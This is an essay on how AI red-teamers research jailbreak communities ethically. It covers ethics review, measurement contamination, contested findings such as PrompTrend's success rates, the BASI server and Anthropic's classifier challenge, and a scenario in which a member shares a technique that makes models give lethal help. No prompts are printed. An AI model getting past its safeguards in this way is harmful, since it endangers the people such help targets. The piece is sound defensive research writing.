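Internal review is the easiest substitute for an ethics board. Colleagues understand the technology, can read confidential results and may answer the same day. But they work for an organisation that wants the results, and they may not want to obstruct a friend's project. The Common Rule bars board members from reviewing projects in which they have a conflicting interest. A company could copy that rule and add one outsider with the power to stop a project. Without someone who has that power, internal review may be no more effective than the committee in Zurich.

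After the Linux affair, Michael Oakes, who was about to become Minnesota's interim head of research, told Times Higher Education that the university department, not the ethics board, should oversee such projects. Computer scientists would certainly have understood the patches better, but that expertise might not have been enough. The professor who supervised the study belonged to that department, and the reviewers who admired his paper were also experts, but the maintainers saw the problem most clearly.

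Outside advisers are more independent. A company can pay an ethics board run by another organisation, and Hantke and colleagues describe a proposal for federated review boards to examine security studies early. The Tor project, which makes software for anonymous browsing, has a safety board that comments on planned studies of its network. An independent jailbreaker could at least describe her plan to an experienced researcher and a lawyer before she joins a server. They couldn't stop her, but they might notice a risk she had missed, and she would find it harder to claim later that nobody had warned her.

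Communities can also review research themselves. Wikipedia has a process through which researchers describe their projects, and the moderators of a hobbyist jailbreak server could do something similar in a single channel. The communities in the Minnesota and Zurich studies would probably both have objected if anyone had asked them. Criminals should not get a veto over research into their crimes, so researchers who study them should consult people who can speak for the victims, such as a fraud charity or the company whose customers are targeted.

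The main objection to ethics review is that it slows down urgent defensive work. NAACL's chairs noted that a board may take several months to approve a plan, and a jailbreak can spread and stop working in less time. But the most urgent step, reporting a dangerous jailbreak to the developer, involves no human subjects and needs no board's approval. The studies that most need review are seldom as urgent. The Zurich experiment, for example, lasted about four months, and starting it later would have made nobody less safe.

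Boards can also work faster than critics assume. Under the HHS regulations, a single experienced member can approve certain minimal-risk studies and minor changes to approved ones, though only the full board can reject a study. A researcher could also get advance approval for a general plan covering which forums she may read, what she may ask and how much she may spend. She would then need a new decision only to go beyond that plan.

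The plan should also cover emergencies. The Common Rule lets a researcher change an approved study without prior approval when necessary to remove an immediate hazard to a subject, but the exception does not mention anyone else. If a community member tells her he will attack a hospital tonight, the patients at risk are not subjects of her study. She should warn the hospital whatever the rule allows, but she will act sooner if her plan already includes such warnings.

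## How taking part distorts what researchers measure

Researchers who deceive people or pay criminals usually justify it by what they expect to learn. The justification fails if their own involvement has spoiled the results. Contamination is any way in which researchers' presence, or their use of material that circulates in a community, distorts what they measure. It can happen in five ways:

- Members behave differently because of the researcher.
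- Researchers mistake one another for members.
- Researchers' visits and purchases look like demand.
- The posts that researchers can see misrepresent what attackers use.
- Well-known techniques find their way into safety tests and training data.

### Members who respond to the researcher

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, is one of the best-known covert studies of a small group. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, predicted that a great flood would come on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group, pretending to believe her. According to the book, when no flood came, the most committed members kept their faith and began seeking converts, which they had hardly done before. The book became a classic illustration of cognitive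 dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with the facts.

Festinger's papers at the University of Michigan became available in early 2025, according to the history website Bunk. In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) used the observers' own notes to argue that they had helped produce the behaviour they reported. Even their arrival influenced the group. One observer, Liz Williams, introduced herself with an invented dream in which a shining man saved her from a flood, and another noted that Martin took such newcomers as "independent confirmation of the whole business". Williams later pretended to receive messages from extraterrestrials for a member she disliked.

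Riecken became something close to a leader. Martin called him Brother Henry and told him he was "the favorite son of the Most God". When the saucers failed to appear, she produced a message to explain why, and Riecken mocked it and walked out. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of her most devoted followers, went out after him. Riecken said he was losing his faith and asked for help, and Laughead answered at length that he himself had given up too much to doubt. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and wrote a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that the flood had been cancelled.

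Riecken took Laughead's speech as support for Festinger's theory, and the new message became central to the book. But Laughead was answering a plea from a researcher, and Martin wrote the message just after the same researcher had encouraged her. Kelly says that Riecken admitted to having "precipitated" the climax of the study. But in the note Kelly quotes, Riecken wrote only that he had caused a scene inside the house by leaving it. Martin had already tried one explanation and might well have found another without him. Nobody can now tell, because the observers' involvement made it impossible to see what the group would have done alone.

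Riecken's later interviews had the same flaw. He claimed that the space beings had appointed him their "earthly verifier", so members were describing their faith to someone they believed represented it.

Kelly also argues that the group had sought converts for months before the flood was due and broke up soon afterwards. If so, the book misreported what happened, but this is a separate problem from contamination, since an observer who never spoke could have made the same error. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief in *Alarm Bells Went Off* that the study had ethical problems, but he doubted that they damaged the idea of cognitive dissonance as much as Kelly seems to think. He thought Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' belief in UFOs deepened. Kelly replies in his paper that only continued belief in the failed prophecy would count. Gulyas may be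 right about the theory, which does not depend on one case, but this case is still poor evidence of how believers behave when left to themselves, particularly as the researchers and their observers made up about a third of the group.

Observers can reduce their influence on a group by holding back, but that may not be enough. When a member begged Marsh Ray, a paid observer who arrived on Christmas Day, for guidance, he said he had none to give. Martin still had Ray bless the meal, and told him it was their happiest Christmas "because YOU have come".

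A small jailbreak server may be nearly as easy to influence. Suppose a researcher asks in a quiet channel whether anyone has got a model to write phishing emails. Three members who had never thought of it try it, and she records that members are interested in phishing. To test for this, she can mark every conversation she started or steered and compare the rest with what members discussed before she joined. If phishing comes up only in the marked conversations, she has measured the effect of her question. She should also compare the server with a similar one she only reads, since interests can shift for other reasons, such as the release of a new model. Kelly makes a similar comparison when he notes that studies of other groups with failed prophecies generally found no surge in recruiting.

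The best way to reduce this distortion is to read a server's old messages before posting in it. Once the researcher starts posting, she should exclude answers to her own questions when counting what members talk about. She should also turn down roles such as moderator or chief tester of prompts, because they would give members a reason to seek her approval.

Researchers who only read posts can also change members' behaviour if members find out about them. In their 2024 survey, Hughes and colleagues warn of an "observer effect", in which members may change their habits or move elsewhere after somebody leaks their forum's database. A published study that names a server could have the same effect, so researchers who return to that server should analyse posts from before and after publication separately.

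### Researchers who mistake one another for members

In 2008 several groups of outsiders were studying or sabotaging the Storm botnet at the same time. Storm was a network of infected computers that criminals controlled remotely and used to send spam. Each infected computer kept a list of others, so a program could ask one computer for its list, contact every computer on it, and repeat this until no new ones appeared. Kanich, Levchenko and colleagues used this method in *The Heisenbot Uncertainty Problem* and found that the obvious ways of counting gave totals that were far too high. Over a typical day, counting the computers' identity numbers would have given more than 900,000 infected machines, and counting internet addresses more than 300,000, when the true figure was probably below 40,000.

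Much of the excess had nothing to do with researchers. Computers change their addresses, machines that have gone offline stay on other machines' lists, and until October 2007 Storm shared its network with ordinary file-sharing programs. But outsiders made the problem much worse. On one day in April 2008, the team listed seven other parties in the network that were posing as infected computers or watching them. One in Germany was flooding the network with thousands of fake addresses, and one on the east coast of the United States had 257 identities at a single address. The team's own program picked a new random identity for every message, so to anyone else counting identities, it would eventually have looked like millions of infected computers.

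To remove impostors, the team contacted every machine about twice a minute and dropped those that never answered, announced new machines implausibly fast or passed on too many impossible addresses. The team could check its work because a bug in Storm limited it to 32,767 identity numbers, so a machine with any other number was not infected with Storm. The two methods agreed closely.

Earlier rules had seemed just as sensible but had failed. In one sample from the period when Storm shared its network with file-sharers, 35% of the machines were actually infected. One rule classified 94% as infected, and another identified only one infected machine.

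A researcher on a chat server has no list of valid identity numbers to check accounts against, and a good persona is meant to be indistinguishable from a member. Suppose 40 accounts are active on a server and 14 of them, or 35%, have asked about phishing. If eight of those 14 belong to researchers from different organisations who all joined to study the same question, the true share among members is 6 out of 32, or about 19%. If none of the 14 belong to researchers but eight of the other accounts do, the share is 14 out of 32, or about 44%. A researcher who suspects that eight of the accounts are colleagues but cannot tell which should therefore publish the range of 19% to 44%.

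A researcher can at least remove her own accounts from her data and report how many she used. Teams that trust one another could compare lists of personas in confidence, though a leaked list would expose everyone on it. On a hobbyists' server, the moderators may know who the researchers are.

Kanich and colleagues recommend that authors explain how they distinguished infected machines from other participants and state the assumptions behind their counts, but admit they have no complete solution. A skilled researcher can write software that looks exactly like a bot, and a criminal could make some bots behave oddly so that researchers exclude them from the data.

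### Visits and purchases that look like demand

Researchers can also inflate a measurement just by visiting a site, even if nobody mistakes them for members. DDoS-for-hire services, known as booters, sell attacks that flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied what happened after police seized 49 booter web addresses in December 2022 and 13 more in May 2023. They ran the page shown to anyone who tried to visit a seized site, and it recorded about 2.7 million visits by the end of July 2023.

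Those 2.7 million visits overstate the number of attempts to buy an attack. Some came from the researchers' own equipment, which they removed from the data, and about 31% came from bots such as search engine crawlers. The bots' share rose from about 15% at first to 40–50% by the end, because customers stopped visiting while the bots continued. This rise can hide much of a decline in visits by people. If total visits halve while the bots' share rises from 15% to 45%, visits by people have fallen by about 68%.

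Vu and colleagues did not name any of the sites because they wanted to avoid sending them customers, harming the people involved, or creating "artificial traffic" that would confuse later measurements. Visits from curious readers, journalists and other researchers would have looked like interest in buying an attack. Withholding the names makes the findings harder to check, so the team offers its data to other researchers through the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, under a legal agreement.

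One way to test whether demand is real is to count its sources. Some booters let other programs order attacks automatically, and one had a surge of about 500 such sessions a day. Nearly all of them came from a single customer, whose software probably had not detected that the booter was gone.

Another test is to compare several measures that have different weaknesses. In all four of the team's sets of attack records, the seizures reduced attacks for six weeks at most. Booters that returned under new addresses had 80–90% fewer visits than before, which on its own might have suggested that the trade had collapsed.

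Researchers who study jailbreaks can mistake one another's activity for real demand. PrompTrend, a system built by Gasmi and colleagues to collect jailbreaks from online communities, scores each prompt partly on how much attention it has received. On Reddit, it prioritizes discussions with many comments relative to upvotes. A researcher from another team who asks a few questions under a prompt could make it look like an important discovery. Similarly, a criminal chatbot's sales and customer reviews include those from researchers who bought it.

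Researchers can limit this distortion by leaving as few traces as possible and recording the ones they do leave. They can save a prompt once and work from the copy, without voting on it. If they log their visits, comments and purchases, they can subtract them from their results and publish the totals so that others can do the same.

### Posts that misrepresent what attackers use

An accurate count of posts can still give a false picture of what attackers do. In October 2016, Hack Forums closed its section on booters and banned advertisements for them. Vu and colleagues report that the trade scattered to Discord and Telegram channels, though a count of posts on Hack Forums would have suggested that it had vanished. After the first seizures in 2022, posts on Hack Forums that mentioned the FBI rose sharply, but most were about FBI news that had little to do with the seizures. Posts about Britain's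 National Crime Agency also rose, prompted by the agency's own posts there. The researchers could explain both increases because they read the posts as well as counting them.

In the 2024 survey, Hughes and colleagues list other reasons why posts mislead. Many members read without posting. Sellers who have run out of stock sometimes raise the price to an absurd level to keep a listing online, which inflates estimates of what criminals earn. Other sellers trade with their own dummy accounts to build a reputation. Of the studies in the survey, 96% focused on English-language forums, and about three quarters did not check their results against an outside source.

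For PrompTrend, Gasmi and colleagues started with 352 candidate jailbreaks and kept 198 after discarding unreadable files and near-duplicates. They altered each one in 71 ways and tried the results on four OpenAI models and five Anthropic models, which newer ones have since overtaken. Only 2.0% of attempts clearly succeeded. Another 44.9% got an ambiguous or partly compliant answer, so a less strict definition of success could have produced a much higher figure.

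| Where the prompts came from | Prompts | Success rate, all models | Claude models | OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discord | 85 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 1.6% |
| Reddit | 62 | 2.1% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| Security forums | 15 | 1.7% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| GitHub (a site for sharing code) | 36 | 1.3% | 0.9% | 1.8% |

The community a tester takes prompts from affects which company looks safer, so a ranking based on a single community is of little use. A tester who used only Discord prompts would have found Anthropic's models more than twice as easy to jailbreak as OpenAI's, while one who used only GitHub prompts would have found the reverse. Gasmi and colleagues call these differences small in practical terms.

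The success rates average over 71 altered versions of each prompt, but an attacker would use whichever version worked best, so the rates do not show how well the prompts worked for the people who posted them. Duplicates may also have distorted the rates. The paper reports 199,368 tests and attributes the number to retries after technical failures. But 199,368 is exactly 312 × 71 × 9, and the team had 312 prompts before it removed the duplicates. The tests therefore probably included the duplicates, which would mean that widely copied prompts counted more than once.

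PrompTrend also rates each prompt's seriousness from 0 to 100, and none scored above 47. Gasmi and colleagues conclude that severe threats are rare in public forums and that the most dangerous techniques probably stay private. They may be right, but the scores alone can't establish this, because the scale might score dangerous prompts too low and nobody had a set of private jailbreaks to test it on.

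A good test is to compare posts with evidence of what people did. Hughes and colleagues describe studies that checked forum data against Bitcoin payments, arrest reports and companies' records of attacks. For jailbreaks, the best evidence is in AI developers' logs. A researcher could give a developer the prompts she has collected and ask how often each one, or a close variant, appears in real use. The developer may refuse, and she would have to trust its answer, but even a rough ranking would show whether the prompts people discuss most are the ones they use.

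Without such evidence, she should draw on several venues and languages and describe her results as what people posted there. For example, data from four English-language Discord servers can support claims about jailbreaks posted on those servers, but not about the jailbreak threat as a whole.

### Known jailbreaks in safety tests

A jailbreak that circulates widely enough ends up in the tests that researchers use to judge models. It may also end up in training, because developers deliberately train models to refuse known attacks and may pick up others by accident when they collect text from the web. Both kinds of training are good for users, but a test made of familiar prompts then measures how well the model has learned those prompts, which may be a poor guide to how it would handle a new one.

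Circulating jailbreaks also influence the people who invent new ones. In *Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), 92 volunteers tried to get GPT-3.5 to write a fake news story. The model is long out of date, but the findings about how people think may still be more useful than those about the model. The researchers gave the volunteers no examples, to avoid influencing them. Even so, of the 46 who rated themselves as knowing more about jailbreaking, 41 imitated existing jailbreaks to some degree, often reusing the same keywords. The paper gives this as 95.3%, but 41 out of 46 is 89%.

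The novices' prompts were more varied, and Yu and colleagues suggest that the novices may have been less influenced by what they had already seen. Some novices came up with an approach that was absent from the researchers' collection of 448 existing prompts, and everyone who used it succeeded at least once. The experts still did better overall, so their imitation was a sensible way to attack that model, though less useful for finding out what else might work. A team that recruits its testers from a jailbreak server may get skilled people who all try similar things.

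Known attacks can also make a safety score hard to interpret. Suppose that known attacks succeed against a model 2% of the time and new ones 20% of the time. The overall success rate depends on how many of each the test contains:

overall rate = k × (rate for known attacks) + (1 − k) × (rate for new attacks)

Here k is the share of attacks in the test that were already known.

| | 60% known attacks | 90% known attacks |
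|---|---|---|
| From known attacks | 0.6 × 2% = 1.2% | 0.9 × 2% = 1.8% |
| From new attacks | 0.4 × 20% = 8.0% | 0.1 × 20% = 2.0% |
| Overall success rate | 9.2% | 3.8% |

The overall rate falls by more than half even though the model has not changed. A developer that ran the first test in spring and the second in autumn could announce a large improvement in good faith, even if the model had become much less safe in between. In a test with 90% known attacks, new attacks would have to succeed 74% of the time before the overall rate returned to 9.2%.

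A team can distort its results without intending to. If it adds every jailbreak it finds to its test and never removes any, old attacks will make up a larger share of the test for each new model. Fewer of 0DIN's catalogued jailbreaks worked on newer Claude models, which is good evidence that Anthropic had learned to block those attacks but much weaker evidence that it could block attacks nobody had yet recorded.

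Researchers should therefore report results separately for attacks of different origin and date. One reasonable division would be:

- attacks that were public before the developer finished training the model
- attacks that became public later
- attacks from closed communities
- attacks that the team invented and has not shared

The relevant date is when an attack first appeared anywhere, which may be long before the team found it. The test date also matters, because new attacks soon become known. Researchers can publish all this information without including any prompts.

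They should also give the number of attempts in each group. A test of 100 attacks, 90 of them already known, includes only ten new ones. If each new attack has an independent 20% chance of success, there is about an 11% chance (0.8^10) that all ten will fail and the model will seem immune to new attacks. With 40 new attacks, that chance is close to zero.

Readers who want a single number can weight the groups of attacks the same way in every test. If known and new attacks each count for half, the model in the example scores 11% both times, as it should. With more than two groups, the score is still the sum of each group's success rate multiplied by its share of the test.

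A researcher can check whether known attacks have leaked into a test by comparing its prompts with public collections. She can look for near-copies as well as exact matches, since community members constantly reword one another's prompts. She can then compare older prompts with newer ones of a similar kind. If the older ones fail far more often, the developer has probably trained the model on them or written a filter that catches them.

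The usual remedy is to keep some attacks private and use them only for testing. They don't stay private for long, because running a prompt on a company's servers gives the company a copy. A red-teamer who posts her new jailbreak to a community server to earn trust exposes it further, and can no longer use it to test how the model responds to unfamiliar attacks. Researchers therefore need to replace private attacks regularly and should keep the results for each batch separate.

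### The risk of staying away

A tester could avoid most of these problems by staying away from attacker communities. The main drawback is that she might miss the attacks people really use, since laboratory work doesn't reliably show which ones those are. Gasmi and colleagues built PrompTrend because fixed lists of attacks go out of date as communities improve on them.

Staying away from the communities would also bias her score. If she tested the model in the example only with new attacks, she would report a success rate of 20%. That could be a fair estimate of the danger from a skilled and determined attacker, but it would greatly overstate the danger from someone who pastes in an old prompt from Reddit. To estimate how often real attempts succeed, she needs to know what share of them use known attacks. She can learn that only from developers' logs or from the communities, and most outsiders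 cannot see the logs.

Old jailbreaks are also worth testing because a developer that retrains a model may accidentally undo an earlier fix, and only someone who has kept the old prompts will notice.

The objection is right about collecting the attacks in circulation, but not every tester has to do it. Some members of a team can read the forums and gather known attacks while others write their own without looking at the collection, and the two groups can compare notes when both have finished. This takes longer, and it won't help much with people who already know the forums well, like the experts whom Yu and colleagues recruited. Once members have seen the collection, they can no longer write attacks without its influence, so the team will need to bring in newcomers from time to time.

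## How an AI red-teamer should handle membership

A researcher becomes a member of a community when people there start to expect things of her. If she reads a forum for an afternoon, she owes its users privacy, but nobody is relying on her. After five months on a small server, she has taken advice, heard things that people wouldn't post in public, and perhaps let them assume she will keep quiet.

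Moneva, Leukfeldt and Romagna write in *Fieldwork Experiences Researching Cybercriminals* that building rapport with hackers can take a long time. One sign of success is that the hackers make jokes and mention the researcher's private life. They are then more likely to introduce her to other hackers. These introductions help her, but the people who made them have vouched for her and may suffer if she lets them down.

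### Duties that collide

A red-teamer who joins a community owes its members honesty about herself, credit for their ideas and some discretion about what they tell her. Her employer or client expects her to report weaknesses in its products and keep its secrets. She also owes the public a reasonable effort to prevent harm. If serious harm is likely, the public should come first, whatever she has promised the others. Most conflicts are less serious and depend on who she works for.

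An employee of an AI laboratory has the most obvious conflict of interest. If a member shows her a trick that works on her employer's model, he expects her to keep it secret, while her employer expects her to report it. She also knows things that members want to know, such as which attacks the next model resists, and could reveal them in a careless answer. Her employer's interests may affect her judgement too. In June 2026, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 after a partner reported a jailbreak. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), this was the first time the government had used such powers against an AI model. Anyone at a laboratory who finds a serious jailbreak now knows that her report could take a product off the market, and may be tempted to play it down.

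Contractors have to keep one client's secrets from the next, and from their friends. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the non-disclosure agreement covers every prompt, answer, finding and message. If a contractor submits a prompt that builds on an idea from a friend on a server, she may no longer be free to tell him that it worked. Before taking a job like this, she should give the client a dated list of the techniques she already knows, and ask it to confirm in writing that the agreement doesn't cover them.

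An academic has no product to protect, but she needs to publish. Some members will want their names in the paper, and others will want her to leave the server out. She can't always grant these requests and still show reviewers where her data came from.

An independent jailbreaker has conflicting interests too, even though nobody pays her a salary. Her reputation depends on impressing other members, and a working jailbreak impresses them more than a private report they never see. If she also lives on bounties, she may have to choose between showing other members a new technique and selling it under an agreement that forbids her to show anyone. Some members may also be her friends, which makes it harder to report them.

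### How jailbreak groups and developers get on

The best-known jailbreaking community is BASI, a Discord server that Pliny the Liberator launched in May 2023, according to VentureBeat. It had about 40,000 members by December 2025, when Pliny and a colleague, John V, gave the podcast interview that Web Directions summarised. The two also lead BT6, a group of 28 people whom they vet for skill and integrity. BT6 claims in its own advertisement, *Frontier AI Red Team*, to have worked for several leading AI laboratories.

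Pliny's main condition for working with anyone is that they publish the data. The research group LMSYS built the website RedTeam Arena with Pliny and BASI (LMSYS, *RedTeam Arena*, 2024). In the site's first game, thousands of players tried to get models to output a forbidden word, and LMSYS planned to release the data after a short delay for disclosure. Pliny also lent his name to part of HackAPrompt, a jailbreaking contest, and says the data from that part is now public.

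Anthropic would not agree to this condition. In February 2025 it invited the public to attack a demonstration of its new classifiers, which were meant to block questions about chemical weapons. Pliny had passed about four of the eight levels when a fault in the interface let him pass the rest by resubmitting an old answer. Anthropic fixed the fault, said nobody had won yet and invited people to continue. Pliny, who had to start again, asked what he would gain by continuing and whether Anthropic would publish the prompts that unpaid community members were submitting. The company added a cash prize but kept the data private, so he declined to continue.

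Anthropic was right not to count Pliny's result, since VentureBeat also reported that the fault let people advance without jailbreaking the model. His complaint about the data is harder to dismiss. He argues that people who do the work deserve to see what it produced, even if they have to wait. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people took part in more than 300,000 exchanges, and four teams shared $55,000. That is no more than about 18 cents an exchange, and everyone outside those teams was unpaid.

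But the data included prompts that had beaten safeguards against chemical weapons, and one team had a universal jailbreak. LMSYS could promise to publish because a model that says a rude word hurts nobody. Anthropic might have released a summary of the kinds of attack people tried, but releasing even the failed prompts would have been risky because they could have worked on a less protected model. Any company should at least tell contestants what it will do with their prompts before they write any.

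BT6 also makes exceptions to its own rule. The hosts of the podcast Latent Space (2025) describe the group in their interview notes as uninterested in work whose data it can't publish. John V was more candid and said the group takes the job if a client insists on secrecy and the alternative is missing the newest technology. "We're open source up until we can't be," he said. Most contractors would probably do the same, but a BASI member who shares a technique with a BT6 tester should realise that the tester may not be able to share anything in return.

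Failing to credit jailbreakers also causes resentment. John V said that several AI security start-ups copy posts from BASI's server to build their products, and he complained that Anthropic's research fellows had presented a method jailbreakers had used for years as a discovery. The start-ups could reply that 40,000 people can read those posts, and the fellows could reply that testing and documenting a method is different from using it, but both could still easily thank the server.

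Developers have begun to pay more for jailbreaks. OpenAI (2026) raised its top reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 when it added GPT-5.6 to its biological bounty. But these programmes admit few people, partly because someone has to review the submissions. Anthropic (2025) said it had made one of its bounties invitation-only so that it could give testers timely feedback.

People who report from outside may get no feedback. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news item, describes the complaint of a security researcher who reported two Claude jailbreaks to Anthropic. He says the company marked them "resolved", that one later worked again with exactly the same prompts, and that nobody answered his emails. This is only his account, and a fix can fail without neglect. But a person who gets no answer has less reason to report privately next time, and he can always share his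 work on a server where people appreciate it.

### What can happen to the researcher

Most of the evidence about the dangers comes from researchers who study criminals or violent extremists. Jailbreak hobbyists are usually much less threatening, so this evidence is a better guide to what can go wrong than to how often it does.

Conway (2021), in *Online Extremism and Terrorism Research Ethics*, describes three kinds of organised harassment: doxxing (publishing someone's private details), brigading (coordinating a crowd to abuse one person) and swatting (making a hoax emergency call that sends armed police to the victim's home). She sees no sure way to avoid them, because they can happen to researchers who give their names, to anonymous researchers whom members identify, and to anyone who publishes. Researchers from groups that a community hates are more likely to be targeted. Harassers may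 also send lies or private information about a researcher to their employer, which is unpleasant for a professor but could end the career of someone on a short contract.

Moneva and colleagues warn that participants can hide malware in the files they send. They recommend using separate devices for this research and asking participants to put written answers in the body of an email. On a jailbreak server, the risky file might be a script that a friendly member offers for testing prompts faster. Moneva and colleagues also found that using a VPN, a privacy tool that hides a user's location, may make hackers suspect that they are talking to the police.

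Conway says distress is milder than being hunted by a mob but far more common. One researcher of extremist propaganda said that he and his colleagues had become "slightly angrier, more cynical" within a year or two. Members of a jailbreak server are unlikely to fill it with execution videos, but they may post abusive stories or sexual images they got from a model. Some of those images may be illegal to possess, whatever the researcher's purpose. If a red-teamer uses a program to copy the server, it should therefore save text and ignore attachments. If she sees such an image anyway, she should report it without making a copy.

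The slowest danger to develop is that she starts to think like the group. Conway passes on another researcher's advice to stay detached and remain an analyst rather than a participant. A member can't follow that literally, because members take part. A request for help with a poison may alarm her in her first week but seem like an interesting puzzle by her sixth month. She will find it hard to notice this change herself, so somebody outside the server should read her notes every month or so and tell her if they have started to sound odd.

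Employers could do much more about all of this. One of the people Conway quotes said that staff at social media companies who look at propaganda get flexible hours and round-the-clock therapy, the police get a little less, and academics "have nothing". That is one person's impression, but a laboratory or university that sends someone into an attacker community should at least:

- assess the risks with her before she joins, and pay for the equipment she needs
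- offer counselling without waiting for her to ask
- tell her managers what she is doing, so that an anonymous email accusing her of crimes doesn't take them in
- help with security and legal costs if members go after her, including after she has left the job
- let her stop at any time without harming her career

Employers should ask for volunteers and tell them about the risks. They shouldn't quietly pass over people from groups that a community hates. Conway points out that many of these researchers do this work because of who they are.

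### Seven rules

These rules are for a red-teamer who intends to stay in a community for weeks or months. None of them is free of drawbacks.

1. Write down the purpose and limits before joining. The rules of engagement that lawyers recommend are a good start, but the document should also say when the project ends, whom she will tell about what she finds, and what she will never do. Otherwise she will be making these decisions in the middle of a conversation with someone she likes. A strict plan can make her ignore something important that nobody foresaw, so she should be able to change it, but only in writing and with another person's agreement.

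2. Say who she works for where it is safe. Members can then decide what to show her. Moneva and colleagues approached 120 possible hacktivists, meaning hackers with a political cause, and 34 agreed to an interview. Hacktivists like publicity more than most hackers do, so others would probably be less willing. Openness may also silence the people she most wants to hear from, or attract those who want a job. On a hobbyists' server she can compromise by naming her employer to the moderators and telling everyone else that she works in AI security and reports dangerous techniques. On a forum full of fraudsters she should say nothing about her employer.

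3. Use separate devices and accounts. A malicious file then can't reach her employer's network, and her username doesn't lead to her family. The trouble is that an account with no history looks fake, and hackers like to check who they are dealing with. If she is open about her work, she can link the account to a public professional profile that contains nothing personal.

4. Give strangers no working help. That rules out prompts and code, and also telling somebody that his prompt works. She can't know what a stranger will do with it. Members may fairly call her a freeloader, because a community that runs on sharing can't survive if everyone only takes. But she has other things to offer. She can explain published research, show people how to report a flaw and get paid for it, or help newcomers with legal games such as Gandalf.

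5. Log everything she takes and gives. The log lets her credit people properly, and helps her show later which ideas were already on the server when she arrived. It could also do members great harm if someone stole it or a court demanded it, so she should refer to them by code names, keep the key to those names elsewhere, and set a date for destroying the log.

6. Decide in advance which threats to report. A reasonable threshold is that somebody seems to mean it, the harm would be serious, and a warning could help to prevent it. She needn't be certain. People on these servers boast and joke constantly, though, and a mistaken call to the police could bring armed officers to a teenager's bedroom. If there is time, she should ask a colleague for a second opinion. She can often warn the intended victim without naming anyone, since a hospital can tighten its security without knowing who is planning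 the attack.

7. Plan how to leave. Access is tempting to keep, and the longer she stays, the more she will owe people and the more she may come to think like them. Against this, trust takes months to build and a new researcher would have to start from nothing. A review every three months, by someone who isn't on the server, is therefore better than a fixed end date. When she does leave, she should close the account, and she shouldn't go on reading through it.

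### A request on a private server

Suppose that Ruth, a red-teamer at an AI company, has belonged to a private server for five months. Most of its 60 members are hobbyists. The moderators know who employs her, and everyone else can see from her profile that she works in AI security and reports dangerous techniques. Tom, a member who has often helped her, sends a message to her and 11 others. He says he has found a new technique that got another company's model to give detailed help with something that could kill people. He thinks it would also work on a model made by Ruth's employer, but he has lost his account there, so he asks her to try it and tell him the result.

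She could run the test at home in two minutes, so she has good reason to decide beforehand that she won't. Doing so would put dangerous instructions on her own computer and might break her employer's terms. Her company has people authorised to run such a test on a system built for it, and they can stop as soon as the answer is clear. She saves the message, calls them that evening and notes the time in her log.

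The red-teamer still has to answer Tom. An honest yes or no about whether the technique works would give 12 people useful information, so she declines to say. But if she usually replies when a technique fails, declining can reveal that this one works.

Suppose members think there is a 50% chance that the technique works. After she refuses, they should revise this to:

chance that it works = (0.5 × a) ÷ (0.5 × a + 0.5 × b)

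Here a is how often she refuses when a technique works, and b is how often she refuses when it doesn't.

| Ruth's habit | a | b | Chance that it works, after she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Usually refuses if it works, sometimes if it doesn't | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| Refuses only if it works | 100% | 0% | 100% |

If the red-teamer refuses to answer only some of the time, community members can learn something from her refusals. The easiest way to refuse every time is to do it before her colleagues run the test, when she doesn't yet know the answer. Her profile also helps, because Tom has no reason to read anything into a refusal she would have given anyone.

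She should also tell him that she has reported it and ask him to delete the message. She reports it first because he might be furious or post the technique publicly out of spite. On a criminal forum, where she had never mentioned her employer, she would simply refuse.

Ruth's report describes the technique, says that at least 13 people know it, and mentions the other company's model. A technique gets the lowest discoverability score on Anthropic's draft severity scale if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, but Ruth can't promise that Tom's other 11 friends will do so, so her company should act quickly. She leaves out Tom's name. The security team may want it to check whether he has misused the model, but they can search their records for the technique, which would also catch anyone else who has tried it. Her written limits help here because they already say when she will name a member.

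The other company needs to know as well. Ruth's lawyers may be reluctant to contact a competitor, or want to wait until their own model is safe. People could die in the meantime, so she should press them for an answer the same day. She can also suggest that Tom report it himself, since he found it on that company's model and has signed nothing that stops him.

If Ruth's company has a bounty, her report could make Tom's a duplicate and cost him thousands of dollars. She should state that an outsider found the technique, refuse any bonus for it, and ask the company to treat him as the first to report it if he comes forward. Some colleagues will object to rewarding him because he sent it to 12 people before telling any developer. The company could reasonably pay him less for that reason, but paying him nothing would teach everyone on the server not to report what they find.

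The next morning one of the 12 writes that he is going to use the technique on his former boss at the weekend. He may be joking, but he has named a victim and a day, and he has the means, so the message meets Ruth's threshold. She calls the police, gives them his username and the message, and makes sure someone warns the boss. She doesn't play along to learn more. If he had only written "imagine what you could do with this", she would have noted it and kept watching.

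Two days later her company blocks the technique, and members notice. Some thank her, but others start asking where she lives. Her employer should already be helping her remove her address from public websites. She wants to stay because the server has been useful and she likes the people there, but these reasons make her a poor judge of whether she should. Her outside reviewer points out that members will now either avoid her or perform for her, and advises her to leave. She says goodbye, tells people how to report a jailbreak without her, thanks Tom privately and closes the account.
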